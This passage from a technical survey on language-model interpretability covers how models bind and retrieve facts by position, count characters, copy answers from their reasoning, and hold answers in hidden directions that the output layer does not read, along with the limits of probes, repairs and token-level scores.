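| None | 99% | 100% |
| Countries | 0% | 3% |
| People | 0% | 1% |
| Countries and people | 97% | 99% |
| Countries and people, using random vectors | 97% | 100% |

Swapping one set of labels made the model answer with the other person's country, and swapping both sets restored the original pairing of person and country. This is strong evidence that the model uses the labels, because a second swap would not undo a general disturbance.

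The labels don't represent token positions. Feng and Steinhardt changed the rotary encodings so that the two people, or the two countries, appeared to have traded places in the text, and the answers hardly changed. The labels also work across some tasks. With three pairs, the model was 88% accurate with labels from the same task and 71% to 87% accurate with labels from three other tasks. Without labels it was 30% accurate, about the same as guessing. It was only 47% accurate with labels from a fourth task, in which the attributes were several tokens long.

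*The Geometry of Contextual Relations* (2026) argues that models find a stated fact by its order of mention. It measured how the hidden state changes when the question moves from one fact to another. In a Qwen, a Gemma and a Llama model, this change had nearly the same direction for new pairs of names, with average cosine similarities of 0.88 to 0.93. When the facts appeared in the opposite order, the direction nearly reversed, with similarities of −0.82 to −0.93. If the state represented the names, changing the order of the facts should not have reversed the direction.

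The positional code also seems to work for facts that change. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) uses texts that list the objects in several boxes and then add more with sentences such as "Put the pear in Box 1." In Gemma 2 2B, very similar subspaces carried an object's position to the last token whether the object was in the original list or added later.

### Three ways to retrieve an item

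Order of mention becomes unreliable in longer lists. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, studied lists of up to 20 groups and found that models combine three kinds of information at the last position:

- Positional: the place of the relevant group in the list.
- Lexical: the name in the question, which the model uses to find whatever belongs with it.
- Reflexive: a pointer to the answer itself.

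The reflexive pointer is useful because the hidden state at "Tim" in "Tim loves tea" can't contain "tea", which comes later. To answer "Who loves tea?", the model therefore can't search for a name whose hidden state contains "tea". It first has to find a pointer to "Tim".

To separate the three, the researchers designed pairs of inputs in which each would lead to a different answer. One pair looks like this:

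| Group | Original input | Source input |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ann, ale | Joe, ale |
| 2 | Joe, jam | Ann, pie |
| 3 | Pete, pie | Pete, jam |
| 4 | Tim, tea | Tim, tea |
| Question | What does Tim love? | What does Ann love? |

They then patched the last position's state from the source run into the original run. The model should answer "jam" if the state carries "group 2", "ale" if it carries "Ann", and "pie" if it carries a pointer to "pie". If the patch has no effect, the answer stays "tea".

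In Gemma 2 2B with 20 groups, the positional code almost entirely determined the answer when it pointed to the start or end of the list. In the middle, it accounted for only about 20% of the answers, and many of the others came from neighbouring groups. The model relied more on the lexical and reflexive information for these middle positions. Gur-Arieh and colleagues found this mixture in nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters.

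The answer "pie" was still ambiguous, because the patched state may have contained either a pointer to "pie" or the word itself. To find out which, the researchers replaced "pie" in the source input with "cod", which doesn't occur in the original input. The model did not answer "cod" when they patched the layer just before retrieval, but it did when they patched the next layer. The earlier state leads to "cod" in its own run, but in a text without that word, the pointer has nothing to retrieve. This is good evidence that the earlier state could determine an answer without containing it.

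Gur-Arieh and colleagues also wrote a formula for the score of group i:

score(i) = positional curve centred on group P + lexical bonus if i = L + reflexive bonus if i = R

P, L and R are the groups indicated by the three kinds of information. The positional curve is narrow near the ends of the list and wide in the middle. The formula was fitted to patching results from Gemma 2 2B and tested on held-out combinations of P, L and R. Its probabilities scored 0.95 for similarity to the model's, where 1 means identical. A formula that always chose group P scored 0.44, lower than the 0.50 scored by one that treated all groups alike.

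The formula also remained accurate when the researchers put moderate amounts of filler text between the groups. With 10,000 tokens of filler, the lexical signal weakened, and the positional signal nearly vanished for the first half of the list, except for the first group. The researchers suggest this may help explain why language models often overlook information in the middle of long texts.

### A character count on a curve

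A positional code can also be a count. In text with a fixed line width, a model should predict a newline when the next word doesn't fit. This requires the number of characters in the current line, but tokens don't come with their lengths and no training target is a character count. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) studies how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku solves this. By the third line of a text, the model reliably predicted newlines at widths from 15 to 150 characters.

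The researchers averaged the network's hidden states in an early layer for each count from 1 to 150. Six principal components accounted for 95% of the variation among the averages, which lay along a smooth, twisting curve, a kind of manifold. A linear regression still predicted the count almost perfectly (R² = 0.985), so a successful linear probe doesn't show that a network represents a number along a straight line.

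The curve helps the model compare the count with the line width, which it represents at the newline tokens. A circle gives a simplified picture. Put the count i at the angle iθ and the width k at the angle kθ. An attention head can rotate the count by a further angle dθ before comparing them, which gives the score

cos((k − i − d)θ)

If θ is small enough, this has a single peak, where k − i = d. The head therefore attends most strongly to the previous newline when d characters remain, whatever the line width. If both numbers lay on a straight line, the head could only multiply them, and their product has no such peak.

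Claude 3.5 Haiku has several of these heads with different values of d. One responds similarly whether 5 or 17 characters remain, but together the heads distinguish all the values that matter. Later layers place the number of remaining characters and the length of the next word in nearly perpendicular subspaces, so a linear threshold can largely decide whether the word fits.

Gurnee and colleagues confirmed that the model uses the character count. Removing the six-dimensional subspace that holds the count greatly increased the loss when the next token was a newline but had little effect otherwise. In a line with 42 characters, replacing the count's coordinates with those for other counts changed whether the model predicted a newline.

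Ordinary text could also disrupt the count. Some of the heads involved normally attend to the previous newline, but in listings of code changes they attend to the marker "@@". Inserting "@@" into ordinary prose drew their attention away from the previous newline and disrupted the prediction of the next one, which had a probability of 0.79 before the insertion. Most of the 180 character pairs tested had only a moderate effect.

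The researchers first tried to understand the task using only probes and patching, without much success. They were probing for quantities that the model doesn't represent cleanly, and they didn't expect it to represent the line width only at newlines. They made progress after they split the hidden states into features, which showed them what to look for.

### Copying the last number

A pointer retrieves whatever is at the position it points to, whether or not it is correct. In *The Readout Shortcut*, Liu (2026) found that small language models often produce their final answer by copying the last number in their written reasoning. Liu gave three models 500 GSM8K problems and compared each final answer with the reasoning before it.

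| | Qwen2.5 1.5B | Llama 3.2 1B | Gemma 2 2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answer matches the last number | 97.2% | 97.4% | 96.0% |
| The same, wrong answers only | 94.5% | 95.7% | 90.5% |
| Accuracy when the right answer stands last | 99.7% | 99.1% | 99.4% |
| Accuracy when it doesn't | 3.0% | 0.4% | 2.3% |

These figures don't prove that the models copy, because a model that calculates an answer, writes it down and then repeats it would produce the same pattern. Liu therefore took problems that each model had solved, edited the reasoning and let the model give only the final answer. The table shows the resulting accuracy. The set of problems differs slightly from row to row.

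| Reasoning supplied | Qwen2.5 1.5B | Llama 3.2 1B | Gemma 2 2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 100% | 99.6% | 60.4% |
| Wrong numbers in the steps, right answer kept | 100% | 99.1% | 58.0% |
| Right steps, wrong number in place of the answer | 7.6% | 8.4% | 1.0% |
| Right steps, cut off before the answer | 39.9% | 18.3% | 5.8% |
| None | 10.6% | 1.9% | 1.4% |

Gemma did worse even with unchanged reasoning because the format of the test didn't suit it. In the other two models, wrong steps did almost no harm if the right answer was still there. A wrong number in the answer's place did more harm than no number. Qwen completed 39.9% of the problems from the right steps alone, but only 7.6% when a wrong number followed the same steps. The hidden states evidently contained enough to work out many of these answers, but the models copied the wrong number instead. Most of the problems the models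 could complete needed only one more operation.

The pointer seems to select the latest number that the text presents as an answer, not simply the latest number. When Liu added a wrong number after the right answer in a phrase such as "the answer is 12", Qwen gave the wrong number as its answer in 89% of cases and Llama in 88%. The rates were 45% for Qwen and 26% for Llama when Liu added the number alone, and 21% and 34% when Liu introduced it as a note.

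The effect also varies between models. Gemma copied added numbers in only 12% to 19% of the cases Liu could test. Two larger models, Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, still depended heavily on finding the right answer in the reasoning, but Qwen copied a wrong number only 9.5% of the time and Llama between 4.5% and 31.7%, depending on the number. Liu regards the results for larger models as preliminary. Editing the reasoning tests only how a model gets from finished reasoning to an answer. When a model writes its own reasoning, it may still calculate the number it later copies.

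## Answers held in directions that the output layer does not read

Liu's small models copied a wrong number although their hidden states often contained enough information to work out the right one. Models can also fail at a later stage, when the right answer is present at the position where the model has to give it, but in a direction that doesn't affect the scores of the candidate answers.

### How the output layer chooses between two answers

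The output layer has one vector for each token, and a token's score is the dot product of that vector with the last hidden state h. Suppose a model has to answer Yes or No and gives whichever scores higher. If y and n are the output vectors for the two words, the answer depends only on the margin

m = y·h − n·h = (y − n)·h

The model answers Yes if m is above 0. The hidden state may have thousands of dimensions, but any component of it at right angles to y − n has no effect on the choice. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, use this argument to distinguish several ways a model can fail to give an answer that a probe can read.

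In this example, hidden states have three coordinates. The first is 1 for a valid conclusion and −1 for an invalid one, the second is always positive, and the third varies with the topic. If the output vectors are y = (0, 1, 1) and n = (0, −1, 1), then y − n = (0, 2, 0), and the margin is twice the second coordinate. The last column of the table uses different output vectors, (0.5, 1, 1) and (−0.5, −1, 1).

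| Conclusion | Hidden state | Margin, y − n = (0, 2, 0) | Margin, y − n = (1, 2, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid | (1, 2, 3) | 4 | 5 |
| Valid | (1, 1, 5) | 2 | 3 |
| Invalid | (−1, 2, 4) | 4 | 3 |
| Invalid | (−1, 1, 2) | 2 | 1 |

A probe on the first coordinate is right every time, but both versions of the model always answer Yes because all the margins are positive. The third coordinate raises both words' scores equally, so it makes them more likely than other tokens but doesn't help choose between them.

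The two versions need different repairs. With y − n = (0, 2, 0), the margins are the same for valid and invalid conclusions, so no threshold separates them. With y − n = (1, 2, 0), valid conclusions tend to have higher margins, and moving the threshold from 0 to 2 makes three of the four answers right. The AUC, a common measure of this tendency, is the probability that a random valid case has a higher margin than a random invalid one, with ties counting half. It is 0.5 for the first set of margins and 0.875 for the second.

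Villuri and colleagues therefore compare the AUC of the margin with that of a probe when a model's answers carry no information:

| Cause | AUC of margin | AUC of probe | Possible repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misplaced threshold | High | High | Shift the margin by one number |
| Direction that the output layer doesn't read | Near 0.5 | High | Read or change the hidden state |
| No readable answer | Low | Low | Neither of these |

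### A model that always answered Yes

Villuri and colleagues gave Qwen3-0.6B, a model with 0.6 billion parameters, a list of premises and a possible conclusion, and asked whether the conclusion followed. They used 30 forms of logical argument, each on 20 topics. There were 600 valid conclusions and 600 invalid ones that each differed from a valid one by a single edit, such as a negation. Fixed rules produced another 503 invalid conclusions. The model answered Yes for all 1,703 conclusions.

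A linear probe trained on 29 argument forms and tested on the remaining one had an AUC of 0.964 on the balanced set of 1,200 and 0.968 on all the trials. The margin between the Yes and No scores had an AUC of 0.887 by itself, so most of the information had reached the scores and was not hidden from the output layer. The network still answered Yes every time because the average margin was 4.6 standard deviations above the threshold, and even the lowest was above it.

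Subtracting a single number from the margin raised accuracy from 50% to 81.0%. The researchers chose this number on 29 argument forms and tested it on the thirtieth, as they had with the probe. Putting four worked examples in the prompt had nearly the same effect. It lowered the average margin almost exactly to the threshold and raised accuracy to 81.9%, while the order of the trials by margin stayed similar (rank correlation 0.79).

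The difference between the probe and the margin, 0.076, is an estimate of what the output layer did not read. This difference was only 0.010 in the 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 and 0.008 in the 8-billion-parameter version. For this task, nearly all of the apparently hidden knowledge was therefore available from the scores alone.

Another failure appeared when the researchers replaced Yes and No with arbitrary letters. With one order of the options, the 4-billion-parameter model's margin had an AUC of 0.03, so it almost always ranked invalid conclusions above valid ones, an error that moving the threshold can't fix.

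### Causal questions that contradict common sense

A misplaced threshold seems to explain the results of *Causal Tongue-Tie* (Ding and Zhang, 2026) less completely. Ding and Zhang tested eight models with up to 72 billion parameters on 80 questions whose prompts contain evidence that contradicts common sense, for example by describing a world where smoking prevents lung cancer. A linear probe on the last token of the prompt gave the evidence-supported answer at least 96.9% of the time, while the models' own Yes/No answers were right 35.0% to 52.5% of the time. The gap was about 50 percentage points and did not shrink with model size.

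The probe was trained only on questions where the evidence and common sense agree, so it could have learned to follow either, but on the test questions it followed the evidence. Applying the output layer at the probe's layer gave only 50.0% to 58.3%, so the scores at that depth did not yet reflect what the probe read. Refitting the scale and threshold of the Yes/No scores did not help much, which suggests that the problem was more than a misplaced threshold.

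The best evidence that the models could determine the answer comes from their responses to different question formats rather than from a probe. Qwen2.5-7B scored 26.3% when asked whether one thing caused the other, but 98.8% when it had to choose between two arrows labelled A and B. Rewording the question changes both the hidden state and which output vectors matter, so this comparison can't show whether the output layer caused the low score in the original format.

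### Counts that do not reach the output

Reading a number takes more than one output vector. Suppose the hidden state holds a count c along one direction. The nine digit vectors can turn it into the right digit if the score of digit k is

kc − k²/2

An output layer can pick the digit closest to a count c by giving each digit k the score ck − k²/2. This score equals c²/2 − (c − k)²/2, which is largest for the digit closest to c. The score must rise faster with the count for larger digits, and each digit needs its own constant. If no digit's output vector has a component along the count direction, changing the count along that direction can't change which digit scores highest.

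*The Right Answer, the Wrong Direction* (Garcia, 2026) argues that Qwen3-8B holds counts in directions that its output layer barely reads. The model read passages that mentioned several kinds of animal and had to count one kind. When it chose among the digits 1 to 9, it was right 13.7% of the time, compared with 11.1% for guessing. Yet linear probes predicted the count with an R² above 0.99 in most layers. The probes' directions were almost perpendicular to the output vectors for numbers, with absolute cosines of at most 0.032, compared with an average of 0.013 for a random direction. Garcia also reports near-zero alignment in Mistral-7B and Pythia-410M.

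The low accuracy depends on the test, since other prompts and scoring rules gave Qwen3-8B between 0% and 38.8% on the same task without any repair. The low cosine is also weaker evidence than it seems, because the effect on a score depends on both the angle and how far the hidden state moves. A probe for the token that Garcia's model was about to write had a cosine of only 0.115. In Villuri and colleagues' 4-billion-parameter model, the cosine between y − n and the average difference between valid and invalid cases was 0.26, yet the margin separated the two groups as well as the best probe direction did.

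*Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026) similarly concludes that the cosine between the direction that detects a behaviour and the direction that changes it doesn't predict how easily a researcher can steer that behaviour. The cosine was near chance for both output format and hallucination, but the direction that changed the format also detected it almost perfectly, while the direction that changed hallucination was a much poorer detector of it.

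Garcia's explanation for the misalignment starts from the training signal. At each position, the gradient of the loss for the output vector uₜ of token t is

∂L/∂uₜ = (pₜ − yₜ)h

where pₜ is the token's predicted probability and yₜ is 1 if it is the true next token and 0 otherwise. Training therefore moves the vector for "3" towards hidden states that come before a 3. In ordinary text, most of these occur in dates, lists and other places where the model isn't counting, so the count direction has little influence on the vector.

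To test this, Garcia trained only the nine digit vectors. Training on arithmetic prompts hardly changed their alignment with the count direction, and counting accuracy fell from 24.5% to 18.0%. When the vectors were trained on counting prompts instead, their cosine with the count direction rose from 0.0074 to 0.0280 and accuracy reached 51.5%. The result rules out a simple shortage of digits in training, but almost any explanation would predict that training on counting improves counting.

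Some of the information may already be missing at the answer position. In *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026) asked Llama, Qwen and Gemma models how often a letter occurs in a word. The correct answers were evenly divided between 1, 2 and 3, so guessing would score 33%, and the models scored close to that. In most layers, linear probes could read the count from the last token of the word with more than 80% accuracy, even for words they had not trained on. In Qwen2.5-3B, probe accuracy stayed below 80% at the end of the prompt, where the model gives its answer.

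Datta and colleagues also applied the output layer at each depth. In the last layers, the wrong answer's lead over the right one grew, and they describe this as active suppression of the right answer. But they measured this only on questions the models got wrong. The wrong answer has to be ahead by the end on those questions, so its lead may grow even if no component specifically suppresses the right one. Patching gave some further support for suppression, since restoring one attention head in Qwen's final layer to its clean state made the output worse.

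One explanation probably won't cover all counting failures. *List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon* (2026) found that different model families give different wrong numbers for the same lists.

### What a successful repair proves

If a repair makes the model give the right answer, the answer may have come from the network or from the repair. A repair with fewer fitted parameters is less able to learn the task. Villuri and colleagues' threshold has one parameter, which can't distinguish a valid conclusion from an invalid one by itself. The improvement to 81% is therefore strong evidence that the ranking was already in the model's scores.

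Garcia's repairs fit many more parameters. These are their results for counting animals in Qwen3-8B:

| Repair | Choosing among nine digits | Writing freely |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.7% | 7.2% |
| Retrain the nine digit vectors | 60.7% | 0% |
| Retrain attention parameters | 96.0% | 83.1% |
| Add 100 to the score of the digit a probe predicts | 98.7% | 72.4% |

The 83.1% comes from models trained on a mixture of counting and addition. Models trained only on counting animals averaged 96%.

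Retraining the digit vectors changes 36,864 parameters and leaves the hidden states unchanged. In effect, it fits a linear classifier to the last hidden state and installs it in the output layer. Its success shows that the count could be decoded from that state, which a probe could also have shown, but not that the original network used the count.

The retrained vectors also do much worse than the probe that reads an early layer and supplies its own digit. The count may be less exact by the last layer, where Garcia reports an R² of 0.974. If counts from 1 to 9 are equally common, their variance is 6.67, so the errors at that R² would have a standard deviation of about 0.42. If the errors were also normally distributed, rounding would give the right digit only about 80% of the time.

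When the model with new digit vectors could output any token, it never gave the right number, because other tokens, such as spaces and ordinary words, outscored the digits. When Garcia allowed only digits in the output, accuracy returned to 59.2%. The digits were outscored partly because their vectors are shorter than average. Tripling the vectors' length without changing their direction raised accuracy over the full vocabulary from 0% to 26.5%.

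Retraining attention changes how information moves through the network. Garcia retrained 7.67 million attention parameters on counting examples. Before the retraining, the output layer gave the right digit a median rank of about 56,000 when applied to the last layer. Afterwards, it ranked the right digit first. This fits the idea that retraining redirected a count the network already held, but so much training could also have taught the network a better way to count.

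In a web summary also titled *The Right Answer, the Wrong Direction*, Garcia reports that retraining only the MLP layers gave 96.0% accuracy, while retraining attention gave 63.5% in the same comparison. Yet the right digit's median rank improved only to 3,384 with MLP retraining, compared with 9 with attention retraining. Accuracy here presumably compares the digits only with one another. Garcia thinks the contrast supports the geometric account, because only the attention repair greatly improved alignment. But the MLP result also shows that a network can get much better at the task without fixing the alignment that supposedly caused the failure.

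Adding 100 to the score of the probe's chosen digit makes the model display the probe's answer. This tests the probe, not the network.

Adding the probe's direction to a hidden state is a more informative test, because the rest of the network must turn the change into an answer. Ding and Zhang tried this in Qwen2.5-7B, and accuracy changed by at most 2.5 percentage points. Replacing the entire late-layer state with one from a matching common-sense question corrected 24 of 42 wrong answers (57.1%). The replacement came from another question, so this shows that the state at that position can control the answer, but not that the original state contained the right one.

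Removing the main direction in which paired questions differed made the model's predictions for the two questions in a pair almost identical, eliminating 96.3% of the measured difference. Removing a random direction had almost no effect. The main direction therefore affects the output, though it may carry more information than the causal answer. A method designed to erase all linearly readable information about the label reduced the difference by only 21.6%.

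*Interpretability without actionability* (2026) tested steering on a Qwen model that had to identify hazardous cases. A linear probe separated hazardous from benign cases with an AUC of 0.982, but the model detected 65 hazards and missed 79. Steering with features linked to hazards corrected none of the misses. Another steering method corrected 19 misses but undid 4 correct detections.

The same paper reports a gap of 53 percentage points between the model's internal knowledge and its output, which appears to be the AUC of 98.2% minus the detection rate of 45.1%. Unlike the AUC, the detection rate depends on a threshold, so a misplaced threshold could account for part of the gap.

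### An attempt to turn structure into behaviour

In *Located but Not Releasable*, Xun (2026) tested whether locating the relevant hidden states is enough to correct a model. The model was an eight-layer transformer with 25.7 million parameters, trained to predict the effect of an intervention from observations. In some problems, the observed correlation pointed the opposite way from the true effect. On new problems of this kind, the model's answers tended to follow the correlation, although probes could read aspects of the causal structure. Xun fixed the success criteria before collecting the data.

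In the first step, replacing the hidden states of the observations in the middle layers moved the model's answers, on average, 89% of the way to those it gave when Xun zeroed out the observational evidence. Only 48 of 608 problems met the conditions for this test. The result shows where the observations influence the answers, but it doesn't show that the network holds a finished causal answer elsewhere, because the replacement may have worked just by removing a misleading cue.

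The replacement also needed hidden states from a matching run, which would not be available in normal use. Xun therefore built a detector to detect when a problem needed correction, and a direction to add when it did. The detector never triggered on ordinary problems in the validation data. On new data, it triggered on about 7% of ordinary outputs and on none of the 2,400 outputs that needed correction, so the modified model behaved exactly like the original on those problems.

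Xun then removed the detector and added a direction to every problem. One measure of error, a constant pull towards the observed correlation, had to fall to 0.08 or below.

| Strength of edit | Constant pull | Response to the true effect (ideal: 1) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.382 | 0.824 |
| Half | 0.311 | 0.677 |
| Full | 0.264 | 0.572 |

The edit reduced the pull but also made the answers respond less to the true effect. Xun concludes that linear edits at this location have a limit well short of the target. The edit was tested at only two strengths, and the pull was still falling at the larger one, so the results don't establish where that limit is. The declining response to the true effect is better evidence that a stronger edit would not have solved the problem.

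Even when a network learns to extract the right information, its later layers may not use it. *Does learning the right latent variables necessarily improve in-context learning?* describes transformers with a bottleneck that used the examples in a prompt to infer the variables defining each task. The later layers made poor use of those variables for prediction, and the models generally did no better on unfamiliar inputs than standard transformers.

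### Readable before causal

Readability and causal influence can also develop at different times. *Lagged Coupling* (Xun, 2026) examined six Pythia models with 160 million to 12 billion parameters, at eight points during training and on four kinds of task. At each point, it measured how well a probe could read the target, how well the model's own scores separated right from wrong answers, and whether adding the probe's direction changed those scores.

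The probe could read the answer from inside the network long before the models' own scores reflected it. By step 1,000, the earliest point tested, the probe's AUC was at least 0.990 in every model. In the largest model, the AUC of the model's own scores rose from 0.524 to 0.909 over training and passed 0.9 only at the last checkpoint.

Adding the probe's direction had no clear effect in 43 of the 48 combinations of model and checkpoint. In four of the other five, it moved the scores the wrong way early in training, and in one it moved them the right way. Chance alone would produce about two results this extreme. The largest effect was 0.016, less than the measurement noise in the two largest models, so the experiment could have missed small effects in those models.

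The title says that representations become readable "before they become causal". The results support the claim about readability better than the claim about causality, because the probe directions had no clear causal effect even at the end of training. Xun's planned tests for a consistent trend with model size or training time were inconclusive, and the findings replicated only weakly in another model family. Other directions might have had an effect, because the direction that best predicts a label need not be the one that later layers use.

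### Control tasks and held-out structures

A probe has an advantage over the output layer because it trains on labelled examples of the exact task. Garcia's probe had 4,096 weights and 800 training examples, so it could fit almost any labels for those examples. The probe may therefore compute an answer that the network never computed, as in the fifty-token example.

A control task measures how much a probe can achieve by memorising. Hewitt and Liang's 2019 version gives each word a random label that stays the same wherever the word occurs, so a probe can succeed only by learning which word has which label. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. Ding and Zhang used randomly shuffled labels for a similar purpose, and their real probes were 30 to 36 percentage points more accurate than the control. In Garcia's study, shuffling the labels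 reduced R² from 0.990 to −0.042.

A control with random labels can't rule out that the probe is reading a simple cue in the input. The number of times a passage mentions cats is a linear function of its tokens, so it doesn't meet Li, Viégas and Wattenberg's condition for a learned quantity, and neither did the ordinary sum of the fifty tokens. In Garcia's experiment, the probe already had an R² of 0.977 at layer 0.

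Held-out structures are a harder test, because the probe has to work on a kind of problem absent from its training data. Villuri and colleagues' probe had an AUC of at least 0.90 on every held-out argument form. In Xun's small transformer, a nonlinear probe for separating problem types had an AUC of 0.962, but only 0.366 on the worst held-out family.

A probe that succeeds on held-out structures may still rely on cues that all the structures share. Villuri and colleagues checked for such cues by training probes on hidden states from prompts without the premises. A conclusion's validity depends on its premises, so these probes could use only how plausible the conclusion sounded.

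| Prompt | AUC, all invalid conclusions | AUC, invalid conclusions with swapped roles |
|---|---|---|
| Premises and conclusion | 0.962 | 0.915 |
| Conclusion only | 0.817 | 0.592 |

Much of the original signal therefore came from the conclusion alone. The cases with swapped roles give better evidence that the network compared the conclusion with the premises, because each invalid conclusion is a grammatical sentence made from the same words as the valid one.

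A second task removed this cue completely. The prompt described an ant's moves on a grid and proposed a final position. Every false position was the true end of another path, and a probe without the moves scored exactly 0.500. With the moves included, Qwen3-0.6B again answered Yes every time. For paths of two or three moves, the probe's AUC was 0.704 and the margin's was 0.587. For four to six moves, the AUCs were 0.581 and 0.538. Even without surface cues, the probe found some information about the short paths that the output layer missed, but it was far from recovering the complete answer.

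Ding and Zhang's probes were also sensitive to wording. When they trained a probe on one phrasing and tested it on another, it averaged 67.2% accuracy. In a stricter test on a 14-billion-parameter model, they held out two related groups of questions together. On one group of 24 questions, the probe answered only 2 correctly, while the model answered all 24 correctly.

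## What loss and accuracy can and cannot show

A probe can do worse than the model whose hidden states it reads, as well as better, so a probe result can't simply replace a score. Evaluators have to interpret the two together. A high or a low score can occur with or without the computation that an evaluator assumes is behind good performance, which gives four combinations:

| | Assumed computation present | Assumed computation absent |
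|---|---|---|
| High score | A multiplication model trained with written steps that gradually disappear | A path-finding model scored token by token; a language model that solves pictured mazes in text |
| Low score | A world model planning towards distant goals | A multiplication model trained without written steps |

### Multiplication with and without a running sum

Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025), in *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, trained small transformers from scratch to multiply two four-digit numbers, with all digits written from last to first. If aᵢ and bⱼ are the digits of the two numbers, long multiplication needs this running sum for digit k of the product:

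ĉₖ = (sum of all aᵢbⱼ with i + j = k) + rₖ₋₁

The digit is ĉₖ mod 10, and the carry rₖ is ĉₖ/10 rounded down. For 12 × 34 the calculation is:

| k | Products | Carry in | ĉₖ | Digit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 × 4 = 8 | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| 1 | 2 × 3 + 1 × 4 = 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 × 3 = 3 | 1 | 4 | 4 |

The digits in reverse order give 408.

The researchers trained one two-layer model only on multiplication questions and their answers. They trained another two-layer model with written steps between question and answer, and removed eight tokens of those steps at each pass through the data until none were left. By the end, both models had the same task of answering without written steps. The model trained with steps got every test product right, while the standard model got fewer than 1% right.

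The standard model still got about 81% of the eight digits right on average. It had learned the first three digits it wrote and the last one, but its loss on the four in between stopped falling. Neither longer training nor a 12-layer model helped.

Here the low score does seem to reflect a missing computation. Linear probes for the running sum had much larger errors in the standard model than in the step-trained one. Bai and colleagues probed only the answer positions just after the last attention step, but by then the state must already contain whatever the position needs to produce its digit. The standard model could still have held the sum in a form that a linear regression can't read. A behavioural test makes this less likely. When the researchers changed single digits in the question, the middle digits of the standard model's answer didn't respond to all the digits they depend on, unlike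 those of the step-trained model.

The step-trained model seems to store partial products at earlier positions and collect them in its second layer. Some of these positions are in the question, where a partial product can't help predict the next digit. The evidence comes mainly from which digits each attention head attends to. A PCA of the last hidden state also showed the ten digits at the corners of a pentagonal prism, with even digits on one pentagon and odd digits on the other. This code is efficient because a digit's parity and its remainder when divided by 5 determine the digit. The standard model's states showed no obvious pattern.

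Bai and colleagues then repaired the standard training by adding a second target. They trained a linear regression to predict the running sum at each answer position from the output of two attention heads, and added its squared error to the loss. The two-layer model reached 99% accuracy without any written steps. The architecture can therefore carry out the computation, and gradient descent can find a way to do it when given a suitable target. The repair doesn't show that the failed model held the intermediate results, because the new target supplied them.

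It is less clear how far the failure extends. Bai and colleagues themselves cite a model with 2 billion parameters that reached 95% after fine-tuning. *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* (2026) argues that digits depend on distant digits only because researchers write the problem on one line. When the partial products are laid out on a grid, each step is local and a model with 321 parameters is enough. The score below 1% therefore reflects a combination of model, training and layout, and is little evidence about multiplication in general.

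### Path-star graphs and the one token that matters

A model can also have excellent average token scores on a task it fails. Bachmann and Nagarajan designed a minimal example of this. In a path-star graph, d separate paths lead out from one central node. The prompt lists the graph's edges in random order and names the centre and the end of one path. The model must write the nodes from the centre to that end.

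The task is easy to solve backwards from the goal, since only one path leads back from there. Under teacher forcing, though, a model can predict the later nodes without finding that path, because it is given the true previous node and can look up the next one in the list of edges. Only the first node after the centre depends on knowing which path leads to the goal.

Suppose a model guesses that first node evenly among the d options and looks up the rest. If the path has n nodes after the centre, its averages are

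token accuracy = (1/d + n − 1) / n

loss = (ln d) / n

With 10 paths of 20 nodes, the model has 95.5% accuracy and an average loss of 0.115 nats, yet it writes the right path only 10% of the time. The fifty-token sum is the reverse case, where the average is poor although the model solves the task. Unlike in the sum, the best achievable loss here is zero because the graph determines every node on the path, so all of the 0.115 nats is avoidable error.

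Trained models behaved much like this guesser. Transformers and Mamba, an architecture that carries a state forward from token to token, fitted 200,000 training graphs perfectly. On new graphs of the same size, they found the right path about once in d attempts. To test for the shortcut, Bachmann and Nagarajan supplied a random first node. The models then followed that path to its end almost every time, except on graphs with many paths, where training was difficult.

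The proposed explanation is that once a model has learned the lookup shortcut, only the first node still produces a loss to learn from. To predict that node, the model must combine a whole chain of backward steps, and getting all but one of them right is no better than guessing. Even models trained from scratch solved the task when the path was written backwards. Bachmann and Nagarajan also tried replacing the true earlier nodes in the input with a blank token, so that the lookup no longer worked. In most settings the models couldn't even fit the training data, but they succeeded on some easier graphs. *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-star Task for Language Models* (2024) likewise describes this method as inconsistent.

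This failure differs from the gradual build-up of errors in long outputs. A model with a 1% chance of error at each token makes at least one error in 87% of 200-token answers, even though it predicts each next token well. In a path-star graph, by contrast, the model never learned to predict the decisive token. *Looking beyond the next token* (2025) lists the effect on generation as a further problem, because a wrong first node misdirects every later step.

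Models can learn to predict the first node from next-token training. In *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why*, Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues (2026) trained models to memorise the edges of a large fixed graph, so the graph was stored in the parameters, not given in the prompt. On graphs with up to 50,000 nodes, the models could predict the first node of paths they had never seen as a whole, in some cases with 100% accuracy. They could do this even when the path-finding loss covered only that node. The embeddings of nodes on the same path had moved close together, so the model could find the first node by comparing vectors instead of following the path back.

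### Pictured mazes solved in text

Scoring the whole task avoids the problem with token averages, but it doesn't show how the model solved it. In *From Pixels to BFS*, Rodríguez Salgado (2026) gave models pictures of mazes and asked for the shortest path as a list of moves, which appears to test visual planning. In April 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved 96 of the 100 main mazes with a medium reasoning budget, 92 with a low one and 15 with none.

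Rodríguez Salgado argues that the models copy the picture into a text grid and then try out paths in words. Anthropic's Claude models do this in their written reasoning, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so even when told not to build a grid. The evidence is weaker for the models with the highest scores, because their reasoning wasn't visible. Their scores rose with the reasoning budget, but a larger budget could help any method with many steps. Visible reasoning isn't conclusive either, because some models solved mazes after writing traces for other mazes.

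Giving the models the correct grid as text tested their ability to find a path separately from their ability to read the picture. With a low reasoning budget, Claude Opus 4.7 solved 90 mazes, up from 31, and Sonnet 4.6 solved 80, up from 2. Both could search a correct grid well, so their low scores on pictures came mostly from misreading the maze.

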